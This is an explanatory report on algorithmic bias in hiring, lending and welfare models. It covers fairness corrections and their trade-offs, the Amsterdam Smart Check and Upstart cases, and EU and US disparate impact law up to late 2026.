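Finding a less biased alternative to a company's model is harder for outsiders. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the straightforward methods require the model or much of its training data, which a rejected applicant rarely has. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) says that investigators still lack efficient methods for finding equally accurate, less biased models.

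### Changes outside the model

Sometimes the best alternative is to change or drop a requirement. Duke Power could have dropped its diploma rule, since employees without diplomas were already doing the work. In an example from Gillis and colleagues, a lending rule based on gross income can disadvantage older people because more of their income may be untaxed. A lender can reduce this disparity by counting untaxed income at its higher real value, without changing the rest of the model.

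Human review can help if reviewers have enough time and have information that the model lacks. For instance, a recruiter might reread applications that just missed the cutoff. But the hospital doctors who reviewed the health model's choices corrected little of its bias, and staff at the Dutch student finance agency added to the disparity. A company should therefore measure selection rates again after the review.

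It can also limit what the model decides. Suppose it sends everyone with a 4 straight to an interview and has recruiters read all the other applications. The model alone would reject no one, but 50% of group A and only 25% of group B would skip the recruiters' review. If there are few interview places, having to go through that review could be as harmful as a rejection.

If none of these changes works well enough, the company can decide not to use the model, as Amsterdam did with its welfare-fraud system. Whether this reduces the disparity depends on what replaces the model. Applicants from B could be worse off if the company goes back to managers whose past decisions were more unequal, so it should compare the managers' selection rates with the model's before deciding.

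## Do the corrections work in practice?

Corrections usually shrink the gap they target when developers test them on existing data, but they are less reliable once the model is used on new people. Some shrink a gap by making one group worse off without helping the other.

### Which methods work best

Since Hardt and colleagues proposed a separate cutoff for each group in 2016, many papers have offered more elaborate corrections and reported better results than separate cutoffs achieve. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found two flaws in these comparisons. Researchers typically set the cutoffs to remove a gap completely, while many rival methods left some of it in place and so lost less accuracy. Some rival methods also started from a more accurate model.

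Cruz and Hardt fixed the first flaw by writing a program that finds the most accurate cutoffs for any permitted gap. They fixed the second by taking each corrected model and choosing the group cutoffs that made it most accurate, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call unprocessing, shows how good a model's underlying scores are, so models can be compared from the same starting point.

Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five census datasets to predict outcomes such as income and employment. The models used four standard learning algorithms, either alone or with one of five corrections, including the reductions approach. For each dataset, they picked the model with the most accurate scores and varied only its cutoffs for four racial groups. They measured disparity as the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. On every dataset, the adjusted cutoffs matched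 or beat all 1,000 models at every level of disparity, within the margin of error. Further tests brought the total to 11,000 models and gave the same result. Changing cutoffs was also much faster than the reductions approach, which took about ten times as long to train as an uncorrected model.

The elaborate methods still produced the most accurate scores on three of the five datasets, possibly because they use more computing power. The study covered only tabular data and one fairness criterion, equalized odds. Cutoffs work well when scores are close to the best possible estimates, which may be harder to achieve with images or text. Cutoffs also can't correct biased labels.

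Later work qualifies the result without overturning it:

- *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes corrections made during training as typically giving the best trade-off, which Cruz and Hardt's tests contradict for this kind of data.
- *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports both benefits and harms from separate cutoffs across eight evaluations in different fields.
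- *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares corrections on synthetic data, which are artificial records generated to protect privacy. Reweighing lost less accuracy than other changes to the data and worked better than the disparate impact remover.

Adjusting a model's outputs is the simplest correction, but developers don't seem to favor it. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that only 17.2% of the GitHub projects it studied did this, while 44.8% corrected the model during training. Organizations that buy a model from a vendor may only be able to adjust its outputs. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested six such adjustments on a replica of a Canadian college's early warning system. One fits a separate model to the vendor's scores for each group, but it needs large samples and can't handle intersectional groups.

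### Leveling down

A company can equalize selection rates in several ways. In the hiring example, all three of these changes give an impact ratio of about 1:

| | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 560 | 176 |
| Select fewer people from A | 440 | 176 |
| Keep the total at 736 | 526 | 210 |
| Select more people from B | 560 | 224 |

The first change takes interviews from 120 people in A and gives nothing to B, which philosophers call leveling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods often level down unnecessarily. They imagine a model that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. A hospital can find more of these cancers by flagging more Black patients and accepting more false alarms. If a gap remains when the hospital will accept no more false alarms,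 it can close the gap only by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps nobody.

This happens because rates can be equal at any level, and developers usually choose the most accurate model that equalizes them. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. A correction therefore tends to select more borderline people from one group and reject more from the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and saw this pattern in both. Readers would not see it in a report that gives only the gap between groups.

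The objection is weaker when places are limited. If the company has only 736 interviews to offer, it can't select more people from B without selecting fewer from A. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that aren't needed to help another group.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured who gained and lost from eight corrections on tables of data. These are the average selection rates for three of them across 32 combinations of dataset, protected characteristic and model:

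| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.9% | 34.8% |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% |
| Cutoffs for equalized odds | 46.5% | 39.2% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 35.4% |

With reweighing and separate cutoffs, the disadvantaged group gained substantially while the advantaged group lost. With adversarial training, about four-fifths of the reduction in the gap came from selecting fewer people from the advantaged group. These averages combine very different tasks, and two of the five datasets were COMPAS and the German credit data, which Cruz and Hardt avoided because of known flaws. Results are worse for image recognition, where a study cited by Mittelstadt and colleagues found that most corrections reduced the true positive rate for every group.

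Leveling down can sometimes be justified. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone while the legality of same-sex marriage was unresolved. The aim was to extend marriage to everyone. A developer could similarly withhold a model that works well for only one group until it works for others. By contrast, when Jackson, Mississippi, had to desegregate its public swimming pools, it closed them all rather than integrate them.

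### Minimum standards for each group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum standard for every group. If the hiring company required a selection rate of at least 50%, it would select 24 more people from B and could leave its decisions about A unchanged. The impact ratio would be 0.89.

In a test on the Adult dataset, raising women's selection rate to the men's original rate reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. Raising it only to the level women reached under ordinary parity, without lowering the men's rate, reduced accuracy less than ordinary parity. These comparisons used training data, so the losses could differ for new people.

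A minimum standard still requires a choice of measure. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that the minimum could apply to selection rates or true positive rates, for example. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a minimum for each group, which prevents leveling down. But minimums may require more resources. To select 224 people from B without selecting fewer from A, the hiring company would need 48 more interviews. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept the need for more resources and argue that hospitals, for instance, should pay for the extra follow-up.

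Chen and colleagues applied a correction only to the disadvantaged group. The advantaged group's results stayed the same, overall accuracy was similar, and the overall selection rate was on average only 1 percentage point higher than with both groups corrected. This approach raises the same legal questions as separate cutoffs.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate, which its staff had previously done. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, reject a higher share of those it investigated and reduce bias. It followed recommended practices and spent heavily on the project, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, part of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, examines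 what went wrong. The city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals, to protect applicants' privacy.

The model used 15 variables, none of which directly recorded sex or nationality. It learned from past investigations, whose labels depended partly on the investigators' judgment. These are the original model's results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
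| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second row as its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. But this measure also depends on the share of each group that needs investigation. Judging by the figures, 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed it. Even if the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would have flagged about 26% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 35% of the non-Dutch ones.

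The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who needed investigation and non-Western applicants who didn't, and less weight to the rest. Afterward, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. But the gap in the table's last measure grew, and so did an existing disadvantage for full-time parents. Before the pilot ended, the city wrote in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

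From June to August 2023, the city used the model on all new applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly rose, and each was barely more likely than before to find a problem. In November 2023, the city announced it was shelving the project.

One cause was probably a cutoff that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labeled as needing investigation, but staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of the people who need investigation and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Its flags would be correct 80% of the time if half of all applicants needed investigation, but only 23% of the time if 7% did.

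A higher cutoff could have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have corrected for a pattern that no longer existed among new applicants, and chance may also have contributed. Because the model had replaced the staff's screening, the city couldn't check whether the old process would have done better on the same applications.

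### Upstart and the cost in accuracy

Upstart's lending model uses data on borrowers' education as well as their finances. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center warned that using education data could harm communities of color. The two groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports an impact ratio for Black applicants below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for seeking a less discriminatory alternative.

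The monitor searched for alternatives by changing the model's variables and training settings. To decide whether one was accurate enough, it tested Upstart's existing model on five parts of the data and calculated the average error. The standard error of this average was 10 points on Upstart's confidential scale. The monitor therefore accepted alternatives whose average error was up to 10 points higher. Two models stood out:

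| Change from existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which was as good as the existing model at predicting default. However, Upstart had already updated its model by the time the analysis was finished. The profit estimates are also uncertain because they assume the existing model's predictions are exactly right, but that model seemed to overpredict defaults.

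In a separate experiment, an alternative model's error was 8.9 points higher than a baseline model's on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This suggests a small loss of accuracy in development may not matter later. The evidence is limited because the monitor used data from the later period to choose the alternative's variables.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations but rejected its accuracy standard. Upstart compares two models on the same data and argues that its investors and lenders are very sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that even a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter in practice. It also warned that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it must be exactly as accurate, because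 they have optimized their existing models for the chosen measure. According to a joint statement on Upstart's website, the company offered its own alternative and said it could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not validate this.

Upstart's method is better for telling which model is more accurate, because differences between parts of the data affect both models. But it doesn't show how much accuracy a lender needs, and the monitor's method doesn't fully show this either. With 15 tests instead of five, the monitor's tolerance would shrink to about 5 points, even though the lender's needs hadn't changed. A more convincing limit, which the monitor says some lenders use, is the loss of accuracy a lender already tolerates before rebuilding a model.

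### Why corrections stop working

Amsterdam's model shows that a correction can fail when the population changes. A lender's correction could also fail if the economy changes, even if the same kinds of people apply.

A correction can also miss disparities that the developer didn't target. Amsterdam reweighted by nationality and made the model worse for parents. The pymetrics models showed disparities at individual positions even though the company had tried to remove bias from each one. Many lenders use Upstart's model with different approval rules, so an improvement in the combined results may not occur at every lender.

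People who act on the scores can also add a disparity, as staff at the Dutch student finance agency did.

A model's decisions affect the data used to train the next version. Upstart's training data included only loans that it had approved and borrowers had accepted, so retraining on more such loans wouldn't show which applicants the model had wrongly rejected. Fraud investigations can skew later training data just as policing skews arrest records.

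Accepting some rejected applicants at random would help. In the hiring example, 380 people have a score of 2. If the company accepted one in 20 of them, it would get 19 more people, about eight of them qualified. But only about four of the 19 would be from B, so it would take many rounds of hiring to learn much about that group.

### What to record after deployment

Relman Colfax recommends testing models regularly while they are in use, along with marketing and decisions that override the model. A hiring company should keep these records:

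| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Applicants' groups and how they heard about the job | A changed population, or advertising that misses a group |
| Each score, the cutoff and the model version | An update or shift in scores that created a disparity |
| The model's recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any override | A disparity added by recruiters |
| Later performance and the date of assessment | A score that no longer means the same for both groups |
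| Performance of randomly accepted applicants | Qualified people whom the model would have rejected |

For each job, the company should report each group's selection and error rates, along with the gaps between groups. One month of data may be too little to show much. With 100 applicants from A and 25 from B each month, the company would need about seven months of data to have a good chance of detecting the original gap in selection rates. Gaps in error rates would take longer to detect because the company must wait to see how people perform.

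The company should also keep using its old procedure for a random share of applicants, so it can compare the two under the same conditions. Before launch, it should decide which results would lead it to change or suspend the model.

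## What does the law require and permit?

European and American law both restrict disparate impact. The EU included a duty to look for bias in its AI Act, then postponed that duty. In the United States, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, while private lawsuits and state laws continue. Both legal systems also limit how a company may correct a disparity, because treating applicants differently by race or sex can itself be illegal.

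### What the AI Act asks of data

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to train, validate and test high-risk systems on data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people the system will assess and the place where it will operate. Article 10 sets no minimum representation ratio, but if the company in the hiring example takes its model to a new site where 10% of applicants come from group Z, data that match the applicants at its old site could fall short.

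Providers must also examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, and must identify gaps in the data. Article 10 emphasizes systems whose outputs affect their future inputs, for example when a model selects cases for fraud investigation and the findings become labels for the next model.

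The Act does not specify how to measure bias. Grazioso and colleagues note that it leaves the choice to providers, standards bodies and ultimately the interpretation of EU discrimination law. Annex IV requires providers to state in their technical documentation which metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory effects, so a regulator can at least see the choice. But the maker of the hiring model could still choose to measure its error rates, which are equal across groups, instead of its unequal selection rates.

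A draft European standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, is meant to narrow that choice. Under Article 40, a provider that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. When Buscemi and colleagues reviewed the Act's requirements, the European standards bodies were still working on the set of standards that includes this draft. Without those standards, each provider has to defend its own measures, and most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance instead of going to an outside body. The presumption would cover only the AI Act, so a provider could follow the standard and still lose a discrimination case.

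The obligations for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027. They mostly won't apply to systems already on the market by then unless the design changes significantly, but systems that public authorities use must comply by a later deadline.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU

Older discrimination law already applies to AI systems, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. The EU's closest equivalent to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. It occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or practice would put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Grazioso and colleagues point out that an assessor can apply this definition before anyone uses the system, because it covers a disadvantage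 that a practice *would* cause.

A statistical gap can be enough for a court to presume indirect discrimination, although the gap does not prove it. Once a court presumes discrimination, the company must prove that it did not discriminate. The requirement that a practice be necessary partly serves the same purpose as the less discriminatory alternative test in American law. If another model served the company's aim equally well with a smaller disparity, the company would struggle to show that it needed the first one.

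EU law has no four-fifths rule, and an impact ratio above 0.8 is a weak defence against a discrimination claim. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that gave protection against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. When the rule took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, an impact ratio of 0.89. The court thought this gap did not look large enough on its face, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. Later directives replaced that test with the "particular disadvantage" wording, and in *CHEZ* (2015) the court held that such a disadvantage need not be serious or obvious.

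EU discrimination law protects some characteristics in more settings than others. The directive on race covers work, education, social protection and access to goods and services, while the one on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only work. A credit model that disadvantages older borrowers may therefore fall outside these directives, although national law may forbid it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people subject to certain automated decisions have a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied to them. This can help a rejected applicant contest the decision, but it does not show how many people in each group the system selected, which is evidence that a claim of indirect discrimination usually needs.

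### The federal retreat in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 declared a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." These are the main steps affecting employment since then:

| Date | Federal action |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The EEOC closes pending complaints that rest only on disparate impact |
| 9 June 2026 | The Justice Department issues an opinion against the EEOC's reading of Title VII |
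| 6 July 2026 | The EEOC's withdrawal of its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action takes effect |
| 31 July 2026 | The civil service agency removes the 1978 Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules |
| 8 December 2026 | The EEOC votes to end annual reports on the race and sex of companies' workers |

The Justice Department's main argument is that the threat of liability may push employers into illegal and unconstitutional discrimination, because an employer whose test produces unequal results can protect itself by choosing people by race. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the dispute, selection procedures would be presumed job-related under the opinion, and employers would be liable only for practices with "no plausible job-relatedness." That would largely reverse the second of the three steps in a disparate impact case,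 in which the employer has to prove that the practice is job-related. Duke Power might well have won under this standard, because a diploma could plausibly help with skilled work, even though the company had never checked whether it did.

Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a reply on 1 July. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive. They also object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that it offers no evidence that the law pressures employers into choosing by race. The opinion cites *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), but that case concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing congressional districts. The former officials add that disparate impact law is one of the few things that make employers check whether automated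 systems create unjustified barriers.

The government's worry about incentives has some basis, since an employer can satisfy the four-fifths rule without checking whether the extra people it selects are qualified. But an employer can also respond by showing that its test predicts performance or by improving the test. The lenders in Black and colleagues' interviews mostly responded by deleting variables. The critics have the stronger case on the meaning of the statute, because Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The constitutional question is more open. Kim and Eisler describe the doctrine's status as contested and cite *Callais* as a sign that the current Supreme Court reads laws against discriminatory effects narrowly.

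OPM, the federal civil service agency, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its rules, citing the Justice Department's opinion. It still requires hiring procedures to be job-related, professionally developed and based on a job analysis. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* predicts limited practical effects on private employers.

### The EEOC's votes of December 2026

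Large companies have had to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category each year since 1966. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing these reports and similar ones from other kinds of employers, such as unions and state governments. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the commission voted 2-1 on 8 December to end the requirement for large companies.

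The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the reports raise constitutional concerns and that companies have used the data to favor women and minorities. She says the agency can still subpoena the data when it investigates an employer. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied that it would make discrimination harder to prove. According to the law firm Seyfarth, she had also pointed out at an earlier meeting that employers need demographic data to check their own selection procedures.

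The annual reports count employees but not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates. But they helped investigators decide which companies to investigate. A subpoena is poorly suited to that purpose because the agency must already have some reason to investigate the company. Employers may still collect the data, and some states require it. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60 Year Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* notes that California requires private employers with at least 100 workers to file annual pay reports by race, ethnicity and sex. Since January 2026, these employers have also had to store the demographic data separately from personnel records, which makes it harder for managers to misuse.

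The status of the Uniform Guidelines is less certain. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports a second 2-1 vote on 8 December to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, but NPR's account of that day's meeting doesn't mention this vote. The report is consistent with the EEOC's plans. The agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and had scheduled it to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The change is likely but will remain unconfirmed until the EEOC publishes a final rule.

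Rescinding the Guidelines would have a limited effect. According to an EEOC regulatory plan, Title VII lets the agency make binding rules only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The four-fifths rule was therefore always guidance, and courts already tend to prefer tests of statistical significance. Losing the other selection standards may matter more. These describe how employers can show that a test with a disparate impact is job-related. Employers would still have to prove this to a judge, but could no longer cite the standards. The EEOC says its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

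### Lawsuits and lending

Title VII has not changed. Husch Blackwell says the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and workers can still sue under Title VII whatever the federal government chooses to enforce. Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can reverse the opinion. In practice, workers must now find their own lawyers and experts.

Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, as *Mobley v. Workday* shows. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday argued that it was not his prospective employer, but in July 2024 the court let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Both a vendor and the companies that use its model may therefore be liable. In 2025 the court provisionally approved a nationwide collective action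 for applicants aged 40 and over. Age claims fall under a separate statute that gives employers an easier defense, since they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated.

In lending, the federal retreat has a stronger basis in the text of the law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers most loans, does not mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act forbids it. In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to declare that the Act does not cover disparate impact. For home loans, borrowers can still rely on the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities*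 (2015) that this law covers disparate impact.

States can act too. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. One of the model's variables was the loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college.

### State and city rules

Several states have written AI or disparate impact into their own laws:

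| State | Rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California | Bans automated hiring systems that discriminate, including through disparate impact; employers must keep records for four years | October 2025 |
| New Jersey | Sets out how disparate impact claims work under state law in employment, housing and lending, including claims about automated tools | December 2025 |
| Illinois | Bans AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, bans ZIP codes as a proxy, and requires notice to workers | January 2026 |

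California's rules also give employers a reason to test for bias. If an employer is sued, evidence of its testing and of the quality of that testing can help its defense, and a lack of testing can count against it.

In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Lawmakers later postponed it to 30 June 2026 to leave time for changes. In December 2025, the president criticized the law in an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Companies should check the current text, because the 2024 version is an unreliable guide to their duties.

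New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a duty to audit can achieve little without enforcement. In 2024, researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found bias audits on the websites of only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has judged itself exempt or uses no such tool.

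The state comptroller's December 2025 review found that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The department checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, but the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them.

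### Using race or sex to correct a disparity

Almost every correction uses data on race or sex at some point, if only to check whether it worked. The legal risk depends mainly on where the data come in:

| Method | Where it uses group data | US hiring law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs, or scores ranked within each group | In each decision | Illegal for race and sex | Illegal unless it qualifies as positive action |
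| Relabeling, reweighing or penalties | In training | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Choosing among models that don't use group data | In testing | Probably legal before the model is in use | Probably legal |
| Better labels, or dropping an unnecessary requirement | In testing | Lowest risk | Lowest risk |

The law most clearly forbids separate cutoffs for different groups. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, employers may not adjust employment test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to a government aptitude test whose scores many state agencies reported as percentiles within each racial group. The disparate impact remover works in much the same way, ranking people within their group. A company could argue that a model's score is not a test result, but a court would probably reject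 that argument.

Even without this ban, separate cutoffs would be disparate treatment. To equalize selection rates in the hiring example, the company would select 48 more people from B who scored below 3. Someone from A with the same score as one of them could then show that the company rejected them only because of their group. American hiring law therefore most clearly forbids the type of correction that performed best in Cruz and Hardt's tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly forbids lenders from treating applicants differently by race or sex, with narrow exceptions.

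### What Ricci allows

*Ricci v. DeStefano* concerned promotion exams in the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The impact ratio for Black candidates was 0.54. Under the city's rules, no Black candidate could have filled any of the vacancies at the time. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. A group of firefighters who had done well on the exams then sued.

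The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters, holding that the city had discarded the results because of race, which was disparate treatment. An employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A low impact ratio was not enough, because the exams were job-related and the city had no strong evidence that it had refused to adopt an equally valid alternative. Under this standard, the hiring company could not justify discarding its model's decisions with a ratio of 0.79 alone.

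But the court distinguished between discarding a test's results and designing the test. It said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Nobody has earned a result from a test that is still being designed, whereas the firefighters had spent months studying for an exam whose rules they knew.

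The safest time to deal with a disparity in an AI system is therefore before the model scores real applicants. A company that tests several models on past data and picks one is designing its procedure, while a company that scores this year's applicants and then runs a different model because it dislikes the racial make-up of the list is much closer to what New Haven did. Once a model is in use, the company can still change it for future applicants, but it should have evidence about the model's validity as well as its selection rates.

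### Training constraints

Reweighing, fairness penalties and adversarial training fall between these cases. They use group data during training, but the finished model can apply the same rule to everyone. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many such methods are not discrimination, because removing bias from a model does not give anyone a racial preference.

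The opposing argument also has support in the statute, which forbids race or sex from being even one motivating factor in an employment practice. Lucas told NPR that employers break the law if demographic data even partly motivate their decisions. Taken literally, this could prohibit training a model to select more people from B. American courts have not settled which view applies to trained models.

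The purpose of the correction is likely to matter. If past managers wrongly marked women as unqualified, giving those records less weight makes the model more accurate, and the employer can defend the change on accuracy alone. A penalty that forces equal selection rates is harder to defend when the labels are accurate. Title VII does not require employers to give preferential treatment because of a numerical imbalance. Relabeling is the method most vulnerable to legal challenge, because the developer deliberately changes people's labels according to their group.

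Voluntary affirmative action once offered employers another defense. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed some plans that took race or sex into account to address imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs. The plans had to be temporary and flexible, and could not unnecessarily harm other workers. These rulings still stand, but DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, warns that companies can no longer defend new actions by saying they relied in good faith on the EEOC's guidelines, which the agency has withdrawn.

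### Choosing among models

Searching for a less discriminatory alternative has a better legal basis. Every applicant with the same record gets the same result, and group data are used only to compare candidate models. Title VII also lets a worker win a case by identifying such an alternative, so it would be odd for the statute to forbid employers from looking for one.

Lower courts have accepted something similar in education. Officials in Fairfax County, Virginia, wanted a more diverse intake at a selective high school, so they reserved places for the best students from each middle school. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023 because it treated applicants of every race alike, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But the case arose under the Constitution, not Title VII.

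Other recent rulings give developers reason for caution. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions and warned that institutions could not do indirectly what they could not do directly. The decision did not concern employment, but its reasoning could be used against a developer who adds a postcode to a model because people from B live there. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the court held unanimously that members of a majority group need no stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a Title VII claim. A rejected applicant from A who challenges a correction therefore faces the same standard of evidence as an applicant from B who challenges the original model.

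A company can reduce this risk by setting its accuracy requirements in advance, choosing among models that meet them and recording why each variable is relevant to the job. The strongest reason for replacing a model is that the new one measures the right thing. The makers of the health model combined cost with illness in its label, and they could justify the change by saying that the program was meant for sick people, whatever their race.

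### Group membership as an input

A developer may want to include sex in a model to make its predictions more accurate. COMPAS, for example, overstated women's risk of reoffending in Broward County. American employment law rarely allows employers to use sex as a predictor. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not charge women more than men for a pension, even though women live longer on average. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice similarly struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different prices.

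Courts have been more willing to accept such inputs in sentencing. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS, it accepted that considering sex improved accuracy. A method that is legal in one high-risk use can therefore be illegal in another, even if the statistical argument for it is the same.

### Positive action in the EU

In the EU, using someone's sex or ethnicity in a decision is direct discrimination, which the law allows only in cases it expressly lists. One of these is positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The Court of Justice has set its limits mainly in cases about public employers that favored women:

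- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted such priority if the employer also assessed each candidate individually and a man could still win on other grounds.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman to a better qualified man.

Lowering the cutoff for group B resembles the rule in *Abrahamsson*, because it selects people with lower scores over people with higher scores. The company could object that its scores understate the ability of people in group B, but it would need evidence, and it could use that evidence to correct the scores for everyone. Using group membership to break ties between equal scores is closer to the rule in *Marschall*, but an automatic tie-break would still probably fail, because nobody would consider the candidates individually.

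Training methods that leave group membership out of the final decision are easier to defend, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on them. The AI Act also does not specify which corrections are compatible with discrimination law. Article 10 requires providers to reduce the biases they find, and Article 4a lets them process sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions.
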